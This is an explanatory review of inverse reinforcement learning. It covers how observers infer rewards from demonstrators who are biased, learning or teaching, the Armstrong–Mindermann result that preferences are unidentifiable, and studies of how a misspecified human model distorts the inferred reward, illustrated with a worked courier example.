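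In practice, the observer sees only behaviour, so Ramponi and colleagues' algorithm, LOGEL, first fits a policy to the recordings from each stage. It then alternately estimates the reward weights with the learning rates fixed and the rates with the weights fixed. Doubling every weight and halving every rate would leave the predicted changes the same, so something else has to set the scale, as the penalty of 1 per minute does for the courier.

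Ramponi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the weights shrinks as the number of recordings per stage grows. Watching more stages doesn't remove the bias caused by mistakes in estimating Gₜ, though it reduces the rest of the error. The number of useful stages is also limited, because a learner who reaches the optimum stops changing. They tested the method on a simulated grid and simulated robots, and report that the remaining bias did not affect the recovered weights there. Those tests don't show whether people learn by anything close to this rule.

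Learners can reveal preferences that experts don't. A driver on an unfamiliar circuit gets into dangerous situations and then learns to avoid them, while an expert may never get near them. Learning typically appears as a trend in the choices that levels off with experience. If the courier's two long trips came first, that would be weak evidence of learning, since a random order would put both first only one time in 45. A change in the weather could produce a similar trend, so the observer should check that road conditions stayed the same.

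### Doing a task and showing it

A teacher's behaviour also depends on what the learner knows. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If both are allowed and equally quick, a person who is just walking to the goal uses each half the time, but a person teaching the robot walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

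Milli and Dragan call the first person literal and the second pedagogic. For a whole demonstration d and a reward r, the literal person follows the Boltzmann formula, P₀(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d)). A literal observer inverts this with Bayes' rule to get P₀(r | d). The pedagogic person then favours demonstrations that would lead this observer to the right answer:

P₁(d | r) ∝ P₀(r | d).

Let w be 45 and β be 1. Alone, the courier takes the short route on 62% of trips. Suppose a trainee who thinks w is either 45 or 80 rides along. A short trip is better evidence for 45, so the formula raises the share to 77%. An observer who takes these trips literally infers that w is 38.1. If the trainee instead thinks w is either 45 or 0, a long trip is better evidence for 45, so the share of short trips falls to 28% and the literal estimate rises to 59.4. The courier wants the same thing in both cases, and the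 observer can't correct the error without knowing what the courier thinks the trainee believes.

For demonstrations with many steps, Milli and Dragan use a model in which the teacher also cares about the task. At each step the teacher receives

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + κ ( Lₜ₊₁(r) − Lₜ(r) ),

where Lₜ(r) is a literal observer's belief in the true reward after t steps, and κ sets how much teaching matters. The teacher chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, using the Q-values for r'. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to κ times the learner's total gain in belief, so nothing remains to be gained once the learner is convinced.

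They tested these models on data from a 2016 experiment by Ho and colleagues, reported in *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty people moved across grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group, the teachers, also earned the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration and then act on a different grid. The teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly.

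Such detours are a sign of teaching because they don't help complete the task but do rule out something the learner might wrongly believe. If the demonstrator is teaching, the detours should also depend on the audience and stop once the learner knows the task.

### Which should a robot assume?

Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two possible mistakes is always at least as bad as the other. Suppose the person and the robot share a payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. They compare four pairings:

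1. With a pedagogic person, a pedagogic robot does at least as well as a literal one, because it has the right model.
2. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because the teaching is aimed at exactly this robot.
3. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one, again because it has the right model.

Together these imply that the worst pairing is a pedagogic robot with a literal person. In the grass example, a robot that expects teaching and sees someone on the pavement becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, even though the person may have walked there by chance. A literal robot that starts with even odds would still leave a one in three chance that the grass is allowed.

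Assuming a literal person is therefore the safer choice if the goal is to limit the robot's worst outcome. The proof doesn't show that it is the best choice on average, because the gain in the first comparison can outweigh the loss in the third if the person is very likely to be teaching. The proof's second step assumes that people who try to teach a literal robot don't make its inferences worse.

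The human data favoured the literal robot more strongly than the theorem requires. As predicted, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal one even when people were teaching. Its parameters had best matched the human demonstrations in earlier work, so poor tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

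Milli and Dragan suspected that people differ in how pedagogic they are, and they found some support for this. Their theory implies that such differences would hurt the pedagogic robot more. However, estimating how pedagogic each person was made no difference to the robot's performance. They also found that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about what those people want.

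## Can the demonstrator model be learned from behaviour?

In every model so far, a researcher chose in advance what form the demonstrator's mistakes could take and estimated at most a few quantities from data, such as β or a distribution of planning budgets. Stuart Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* considers whether a program with enough data could instead learn the whole demonstrator model along with the reward. Rohin Shah's introductory note summarises the post's answer as "Not without more assumptions."

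### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the demonstrator model a planner, p. It takes a reward function and returns a policy. Their observer already knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy π completely, and looks for a planner and a reward R such that

p(R) = π.

For every policy π and every reward, there is a planner that produces π from that reward. One example is the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. More observation can't help, because the observer already knows what the demonstrator would do in every situation.

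Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy but tell the observer nothing useful:

- The planner copies π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

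The same behaviour could come from a person who wants nothing, a person who always gets exactly what they want, or a person who always does the worst thing possible by their own preferences. The third explanation reverses the second, and any explanation can be reversed in the same way. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so does the negated reward combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives.

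A negative β in the Boltzmann formula describes a courier who tends to choose the worse route. If the courier takes the short route on 80% of trips, β = −1 implies −(5 − 0.1w) = 1.386, so w = 63.9, whereas β = 1 gave w = 36.1. Changing β from 1 to −1 therefore changes the short route from about 1.4 better than the alternative to about 1.4 worse, which reverses the employer's advice.

Observing other trips can distinguish these two couriers, but only because the example fixes the penalty for a minute at 1. If the short route saved 8 minutes at the same risk as before, the courier with β = 1 would take it on 99% of trips and the one with β = −1 on 17%. If the penalty were not fixed, the observer would also have to consider a courier with β = −1 who gains 1 for every minute of travel and 36.1 for every fall. This courier behaves exactly like the one with β = 1 on every pair of routes, so extra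 trips help only when combined with an assumption about what couriers want.

An observer who makes no such assumption can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues showing that if the reward could be anything, every policy incurs at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward. Suppose w could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so that always taking the wrong route loses up to 5 minutes per trip. The safest policy is to flip a coin, which loses 2.5 minutes per trip on average if w is at either end of the range.

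### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. A prior based on this measure typically halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program.

Suppose the shortest program for the courier's whole policy takes 1,000 bits. Any planner and reward that fit the courier also produce this policy once a short instruction applies the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. The copying planner with a zero reward is barely longer, say 1,020 bits. A realistic account of the courier must also specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. If that account takes 1,300 bits in total, the copying planner with a zero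 reward is 2²⁸⁰ times more probable under the prior.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three useless pairs are close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic pair is much longer. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a realistic pair must contain many choices that the policy doesn't determine.

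This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem. Human bias takes a long description, but the policy is complicated too, so its description may be no shorter. If people's behaviour comes from preferences and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for that behaviour might work the same way. The realistic pair would then take about 1,000 bits, and would be about a million (2²⁰) times as probable under the prior as the copying planner.

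In physics, too, one could describe the universe by a list of every event and laws that add nothing to the list, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics. But physicists can make a lot of progress by predicting events correctly, while here all the candidate pairs of demonstrator model and reward predict the same actions. It is also unclear whether the brain contains anything like a separate reward that a short program could use.

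Even if the realistic pair of planner and reward is the shortest, its negation remains a problem. A program that chooses the route with the lowest value of minutes plus 36.1 times falls describes a sensible courier for whom minutes and falls are penalties, but it also describes a perverse courier for whom they are rewards. Simplicity can't separate the two because the program is the same. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that negating both planner and reward changes the pair's length by at most a small constant.

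Changing the measure of simplicity to penalise slow programs doesn't remove the problem, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward alone. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three useless pairs, but one could build others in which the planner copies the policy in some situations and the reward function rewards following it in the rest.

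### What the theorem doesn't rule out

The theorem places no restrictions on the planner or the reward. Nobody believes that about real people, so a few obvious constraints might seem enough to remove the absurd answers. For example, assuming that the courier does better than chance excludes the perverse courier.

Assuming that the courier does better than chance excludes absurd answers but doesn't identify the right one. It implies that w is below 50, but w could still be 20 or 40. The assumption can also be false, as it is for a courier with w = 80 who underestimates the risk. To correct such errors, the observer needs to know something about where people are competent.

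Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they say which behaviour counts as rational and which rewards are plausible. They hope that a small set of these assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient. They observe that people routinely judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and that these judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone.

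The theorem doesn't affect imitation, because any of the useless pairs reproduces the behaviour perfectly. For the same reason, accurate predictions on held-out data can't show that an observer has found the right reward.

### Training a network to plan like the demonstrator

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a program could learn with modest assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't sufficient, since someone who always minimises the negated reward also plans consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

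Their planner is a value iteration network. Value iteration is a standard way to calculate Q-values by applying the Q-value equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The network runs ten rounds of an approximate version, with adjustable weights in place of fixed transition probabilities. The network is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in the weights or the reward would change the predicted actions. The program can therefore fit the planner with the reward fixed, fit the reward with the planner fixed, or fit both together.

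With known rewards, the program first fits the planner to 7,000 tasks whose rewards it knows, then holds the planner fixed and infers the rewards of 1,000 other tasks. Without known rewards, it works as follows:

1. It trains the planner to imitate 7,000 policies from a simulated optimal agent.
2. It uses this planner to infer a first set of rewards from the demonstrator's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.
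3. It adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit that behaviour better.

The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares gave rewards or penalties and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones: naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a myopic planner, an overconfident one that overestimated the chance of the most likely outcome, and an underconfident one. They also made a noisy version of each, which chose by the Boltzmann formula. They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring the percentage of the maximum true reward that the plan earned. The table averages their results over the six noise-free and six noisy demonstrators.

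| Method | Noise-free | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner without biases | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both learning methods outperformed the two fixed assumptions on average, largely because they didn't require an assumption about whether the demonstrator was noisy. For the six noise-free demonstrators, learning did about as well as assuming optimality, even though five of them were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality was often enough to locate the best square, and an agent that goes there and stays does well even if the rest of the inferred reward is wrong.

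Learning the demonstrator model helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters when some rewards were known. For the naive type, the score rose from 77.3% under the Boltzmann assumption to 98.5%, and for the sophisticated type it rose from 74.5% to 98.8%. Learning without known rewards made little difference for either type.

The last row shows how much using a network lowers performance. Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation of soft Q-values that included no bias. For an optimal demonstrator, this scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the learned planner with known rewards and 88.5% for the one with a near-optimal start. The exact planner also beat both learned planners on all five noise-free biased demonstrators, so the network's approximation errors lowered the score there more than ignoring the bias did.

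Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss far outweighs the benefit of learning. That is true for the noise-free demonstrators, but on the noisy ones the exact planner did much worse than the learned planners, probably because it allowed for too little noise. Shah and colleagues report no result for an exact planner that allowed for more noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning would beat a fixed model with about the right amount.

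### Good predictions with a useless reward

Shah and colleagues also trained the planner and the reward together without the near-optimal start. Acting on the inferred rewards then earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting an optimal demonstrator's actions when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. It predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start and 25.7% for the exact planner, which had recovered that demonstrator's reward best.

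Some of these accuracy figures are low because a state often has several equally good actions. Even so, this is a practical example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The program found a planner and a reward that together predicted behaviour well, but the reward was useless without that planner.

Skalse and Abate say that Armstrong and Mindermann consider learning the planner and reward together, while Shah and colleagues learn them in separate steps. That describes Shah and colleagues' version with known rewards. Their other version learns the planner and reward together, and its success depends on where the training starts.

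Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple simulations. Their assumption that a person has the same biases across tasks is strong, because people often have rules of thumb for particular domains. 8,000 complete policies is far more data than an observer is likely to have about any one person.

### Models trained on millions of human choices

Large datasets of human choices now exist, though they usually pool choices from many people. Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on one such dataset, Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of held-out participants better than models designed for the individual tasks.

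In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. But in new kinds of experiment, only three of the fourteen predicted choices better than the best model without the extra training.

Critics had suspected that such models merely continue patterns in a person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing what participants saw, and the feedback they received, with vague placeholders such as "a shape". Predictions fell below chance, so the models had been using the content of the experiment. This makes the models more credible as predictors, but Oh and Gobet stress that they specify no mechanism to explain how a choice comes about.

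Other systems come closer to a usable demonstrator model. In 2021, Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 risky-choice problems. The network captured regularities that 21 existing theories had missed, and it independently recovered the S-shaped curve that prospect theory uses for gains and losses. GeCCo, a 2025 system by Rmus and colleagues, has a language model write explicit models of choice as computer code. According to Oh and Gobet, these models matched or outperformed both Centaur and the best handcrafted models.

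As Oh and Gobet describe them, none of these systems infers an unknown reward from behaviour, but they could still help with that task. Oh and Gobet propose using the trained models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. If a demonstrator model with the right reward predicts much less than that, it is missing something systematic. But matching the estimate wouldn't show that an inferred reward is correct, since a planner that copies the policy would match it too.

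Many psychology experiments also specify the reward for each choice, so their data could in principle be used to train a planner on known rewards. However, Psych-101 doesn't follow any individual from one experiment to another. Researchers can use it to find biases that many people share, but not to check whether the same person makes the same mistakes in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues' method requires.

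### Information from outside the behaviour

Skalse and colleagues observe that researchers often respond to an ambiguous reward by adding constraints until only one reward fits the data. That reward may still be wrong, as it was when a prior that assumed the courier knew the risk made w = 36.1 the best estimate. The added information must be true and must concern the mistake in question.

The most direct way to learn the demonstrator model is probably to observe behaviour when the rewards are known. In the earlier computer game with fixed penalties, a courier with β = 1 takes the short route on 95% of trips, while one with β = −1 would take it on 5%. A few rounds would be enough to tell them apart, provided the courier cares about the points.

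Knowing that the courier is competent at part of the task can also help. Suppose the employer knows that the courier wants to save time and judges travel times well. If the courier chooses the quicker of two completely safe routes 95% of the time when it saves 3 minutes, β is again about 1. But choices between safe routes provide no evidence about the courier's beliefs about risk, so they can't rule out the false belief that raised w from 36.1 to 180.7.

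Some studies combine demonstrations with stated preferences. If the courier says that a week with fewer falls was better despite the longer trips, that is evidence about w that depends on how they judge weeks rather than how they choose routes. But someone who forgets falls may underestimate them both when choosing a route and when looking back, and both kinds of evidence would then lead to the same wrong estimate of w.

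The observer might also look at how the demonstrator reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is very likely to win, but Bob is playing as if his were even better, and she calls his bet. She may want money and be relying on the odds of the cards, or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These two rewards are exact opposites, and her call is consistent with both. If Alice were a program, an observer could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when she expected to win or to lose. The observer would still have to know what each variable stood for, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

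## How wrong does the reward become when the model is wrong?

Outside information can make a demonstrator model more accurate, but no model of a person is exactly right. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward. Theorists have reached both conclusions, largely because they measure reward error differently and allow different kinds of reward.

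### Which wrong models are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a demonstrator model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the process that really produces the behaviour. If the true reward is R*, an observer with unlimited data will settle on some reward R' for which

f(R') = g(R*).

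The model f is robust to g if every such R' is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f can explain any behaviour g produces, and that f would lead to a reward equivalent to R* if f were correct.

Two rewards are equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards are equivalent in the stronger sense exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward.

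They also prove a lemma that makes robustness easy to check. If f leads to an equivalent reward when f is correct, then f is robust to g exactly when g is the same as f applied to a harmlessly altered reward. For example, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 2 behaves just like one with β = 1 and a reward twice as large. Doubling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, so this error in β is harmless by either definition.

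| Assumed model | When the optimal policies are still right | When the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann rationality | The demonstrator sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only β is wrong |

Strict optimality fails because it assumes that the demonstrator takes every best action and no others. If a demonstrator departs from that rule for any reward, the observer gets the wrong set of best actions.

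Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality does less damage to the inferred reward. The courier in the earlier example takes the better route on 80% of trips, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes β = 1 will infer w = 36.1 whenever the short route is better and w = 63.9 whenever the long one is. Those values are usually wrong, but they always favour the better route.

With three routes, an inferred reward can satisfy one kind of equivalence without the other. Suppose a courier takes the best route on 70% of trips, the worst on 20% and the middle one on 10%. A Boltzmann observer identifies the best route but ranks the worst above the middle one, so a policy optimized for the inferred reward would take the worst route if the best one closed.

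The condition for Boltzmann rationality excludes anyone who takes a worse action most often, such as the courier who underestimates the risk of a fall. It also excludes some demonstrators who follow maximum causal entropy, so confusing the two standard models can reverse the advice. Suppose the short route ends with a choice between two equally good pavements, β is 1 and w is 55. The long route is better by 0.5, but a maximum causal entropy courier takes the short route on 55% of trips because having two pavements adds a bonus of ln 2. A Boltzmann observer would infer w = 48.1 and wrongly recommend the short route.

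Even the guarantee for a wrong β doesn't ensure that the inferred reward ranks routes correctly everywhere. If the courier's true β is 1 and the observer assumes 0.5, the inferred w falls from 36.1 to 22.3. The short route still correctly ranks first at this junction. But as we saw, the lower w gives the wrong ranking when the short route saves only 3 minutes.

This happens partly because the example fixes the penalty for a minute at 1. Halving β should double the whole reward, but here only w can change. If the observer leaves both penalties free and also watches the pair of routes that differ by 8 minutes, the inferred penalties are 2 per minute and 72.3 per fall. A fall is again as bad as 36.1 minutes, which is correct. An observer who is unsure of β should therefore avoid fixing both β and the size of the reward.

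### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate found no comparable tolerance for errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. If the observer gets either wrong, none of the three standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies. The result applies to nearly any model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping or when reward moves between an action's outcomes. For the discount factor, it also requires the demonstrator's actions to affect what happens next.

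Suppose the true risk of a fall is 11% and the courier knows this, but the observer assumes 10%. Now add a strange term to the reward: the courier gains 900 from a fall on the short route and loses 100 from a short trip without one. At a 10% risk, these cancel:

0.1 × 900 − 0.9 × 100 = 0.

The observer therefore can't rule out the term. But at 11%, the term makes the short route better by 10, which is enough to reverse the advice even if w is 80. Larger numbers would make the error as large as we like.

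The discount factor has the same weakness. A bonus of 990 for entering an alley and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later cancel at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.98, they leave a net bonus of 10 for entering.

These rewards fit the data only because the theorem allows any reward. If the reward depends only on falls and minutes, the strange term is impossible and small errors become tolerable. Suppose the true risk is 10%, but the courier believes it is 9% and the observer assumes the courier knows the true risk. The observer then infers that w is 36.1 when it is really 40.2, but the short route is still better. The advice stays right as long as the courier believes the risk is above about 7.2%.

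Restricting the reward can remove the failures, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, but it helps only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. In one of their examples, only one transition has any reward, so a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

They also note that exact equivalence is a demanding standard, since a slightly wrong discount factor might still lead to a reward that is nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine this possibility using a distance between rewards. To calculate it, one does the following:

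1. For each reward, find the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and by moving reward between outcomes.
2. Scale both results to length 1.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance limits how much an agent could lose, relative to the range of possible returns, by optimising one reward instead of the other.

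The standard models still can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Two unrelated rewards would typically be that far apart. A wrong β, by contrast, leaves the distance at 0. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate also show that a reward learned with a correct model can be at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one if the transition probabilities later change, even in a single state.

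The 2024 distance paper also considers demonstrators whose behaviour is always close to what the model predicts. If the predicted behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, as it does in Boltzmann rationality, the model cannot guarantee a distance below 1 for all such demonstrators. For example, at β = 1, a courier with w = 49.9 takes the short route on 50.25% of trips, and one with w = 50.1 takes it on 49.75%. A tiny departure from the model could make either courier look like the other, although their rewards favour opposite routes.

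This example is less alarming than a distance of 1 suggests, because the wrong route takes only 0.01 minutes longer per trip. The distance doesn't depend on how much the choice matters, so it is the same for this reversal as for any other. Requiring every reward to have the same size wouldn't remove the problem, since nearly all of a reward's size could come from shaping that has no effect on behaviour.

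Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use IRL cautiously to learn preferences and should check the rewards it produces. They also call for algorithms designed to withstand misspecification. They cite the example of Viano and colleagues, who in 2021 studied the effect of the observer having the wrong transition probabilities and proposed an algorithm to reduce it.

### A limit on the average error

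Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They describe the reward by a list of numbers θ and assume the behaviour identifies θ uniquely. The observer chooses the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable under the assumed model, and the error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ.

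They measure how wrong the model is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum Σ P log(P/P₀) from the framework of Jarrett and colleagues. Here P is the demonstrator's action probabilities and P₀ is the model's. For the courier with a true β of 1 and an assumed β of 0.5, the model predicts the short route on 67% of trips at the true w, while the courier actually takes it on 80%, so the divergence is 0.044.

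Their first theorem shows that even a tiny error in the demonstrator model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, there is a demonstrator arbitrarily close to the model whose reward the observer infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

Suppose an observer records a courier riding at 17.3 km/h, and the observer's model suggests that someone who chooses this speed barely minds falling. Suppose also that couriers who hate falling especially like speeds extremely close to 17.3 km/h. The range is so narrow that this preference hardly changes their overall behaviour, but it makes the recorded speed much more probable for them. The true explanation is then that the courier hates falling, but the observer infers the opposite. Hong and colleagues consider such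 cases unlikely in practice, because they had to build the demonstrator's quirk around the exact actions in the data.

To exclude these cases, they assume strong log-concavity. If one plots the log-probability of any action against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some constant c > 0. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × D,

where D is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits.

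With plenty of data, the estimated reward can fit better than the true one by at most D, because no model predicts behaviour better on average than the process that produced it. Log-concavity means that the fit worsens at a minimum rate as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. If the true reward fits almost as well as the estimate, it must therefore be close to it.

The upper bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence D, so halving the bound on the error requires cutting D to a quarter of its value.

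How useful the limit is depends on c. If w could be anywhere between 0 and 100, c is about 0.000066 for the courier and the squared error is at most about 1,314, so the estimate of w could be wrong by up to about 36. The actual error is about 14. An error of 36 could easily put the estimate on the other side of 50 from the true w, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the right advice even in this simple case.

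Hong and colleagues also derive limits on D for two particular biases. If A is the number of actions, M the largest possible reward and Δ the largest difference between the believed and the assumed transition probabilities, then

D ≤ 2AMΔ / (1 − γ)².

If the demonstrator's discount factor is γ₁ and the observer assumes γ₂,

D ≤ 2AM |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

These limits guarantee that a small enough bias has a small effect, but the bias may have to be extremely small. With five actions and γ = 0.98, as in their grid experiments, the first limit is 25,000 × M × Δ.

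### When does log-concavity hold?

Hong and colleagues motivate log-concavity by saying that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. They also give a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up is optimal when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is opaque and that Hong and colleagues don't show whether it usually holds.

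It can fail even when preferences change in only one direction. The courier who is in a hurry on half of all trips takes the short route on at least 49.7% of trips, however bad a fall is. As w grows, the curve flattens out instead of continuing to bend downwards. An observer using this model infers that w is 86 after seeing the short route on 51% of trips, but 100 after seeing it on 50%. Small errors in the predicted behaviour therefore cause large errors in w. More realistic demonstrator models may often have this problem, because many include mistakes that persist however high the stakes are.

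Hong and colleagues tested whether reward errors stay small under more natural biases. On three small grids, a simulated demonstrator could walk to a nearby square worth 1 or take a riskier path to a goal worth 3, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. The demonstrators either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. In the Lunar Lander game, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who either misjudged their thrusters or hadn't finished learning. In every case, the error in the reward was small when the divergence was small.

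In a test with human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a single policy to imitate them all. Like the people, this policy tended to crash before travelling far enough sideways. The researchers used it as the demonstrator, but inferred the reward using a model that mixed it with a near-optimal policy. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the human policy's share of the mixture rose.

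This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The model improved by including more and more of the policy that generated the data, so it was bound to become accurate eventually. By contrast, a researcher who adds one known bias to a model might make it more accurate in some ways and less accurate in others. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, which ruled out the alternative rewards that the negative theorems depend on.

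### Why the two groups disagree

The two groups' theorems are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which requires c to be positive and so excludes the rewards that Skalse and Abate use as counterexamples. If two rewards predict the same behaviour, moving from one to the other leaves the fit unchanged, so the curve is flat in that direction and c can't be positive. Skalse and Abate also require a guarantee for every possible reward, so a single bad case makes a model fail, while Hong and colleagues bound the error averaged over the sets of demonstrations that a given demonstrator might produce.

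An error can also be large by one measure and small by the other. The table shows both measures for the courier, and the minutes lost per trip by following the observer's advice on the original pair of routes.

| True w | Inferred w | Error in w | Distance between rewards | Minutes lost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.1 | 22.3 | about 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 49.9 | 50.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 180.7 | 36.1 | about 145 | 1 | 13.1 |

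The first row shows the wrong β, and the last shows the courier who thinks the risk is 2%. Neither measure matches the loss, because the error in w exaggerates the first mistake, at least on this pair of routes, and the distance between rewards exaggerates the second. Hong and colleagues chose not to measure performance because they didn't know where the learned reward would be used, and some environments greatly amplify small errors. An employer who knows which routes the courier will face can calculate the loss directly.

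The optimistic results are more relevant to the courier, because w is the only unknown and other pairs of routes can help identify it. The pessimistic results are more relevant to a neural network that can represent almost any reward, unless something else in the training favours plausible rewards.

### The cost of ignoring a bias

Theorems about small errors say little about a model that leaves out a strong bias altogether. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this cost in simulations. They took the equation that defines optimal Q-values and changed one part at a time:

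| Part changed | Replacement | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann average | Random mistakes |
| Transition probabilities | P raised to the power n, then rescaled | Illusion of control if n is above 1 |
| Transition probabilities | More weight on outcomes with high value | Optimism |
| Reward | Logarithm of gains and losses, with losses counting more | Loss aversion |
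| Sum of present and future reward | Maximum of the two | Caring only about the best moment |
| Discounting | Lower γ, a short horizon or a hyperbolic rule | Short-sightedness |

For example, a courier with an illusion of control of n = 2 would treat a 10% risk as 1.2%. The usual record would then imply w = 296 at β = 1.

In one experiment, Chan and colleagues used 20 random environments with ten states and 64 candidate rewards. They scored the observer by the negative log of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores were better. When demonstrators had a systematic bias and the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality, the observer could score worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

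The effect's size depends on the scoring rule and on the assumed β, which was 10. Suppose w is 80, but the prior gives equal probability to 20 and 80. An observer who keeps the prior scores 0.69. One who sees eight short trips in ten scores 18 if they assume β = 1, and 180 if they assume β = 10. The last two observers make the same mistake, but the one who assumes β = 10 is far more confident. A lower β would probably have made Boltzmann rationality look less bad in the simulations, without correcting the bias.

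An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. Observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Observers who confused a short planning horizon with a low discount factor usually did too. This gives some support for modelling a known bias even when nobody can measure it precisely.

### Why a biased demonstrator can reveal more

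Chan and colleagues also found that a biased demonstrator can be more informative than an optimal one if the observer knows the bias. With 30 recorded steps in the random environments, every type of bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the observer did better than with an optimal demonstrator. They chose the best strength for each type after seeing the results, so this doesn't show that a bias usually helps.

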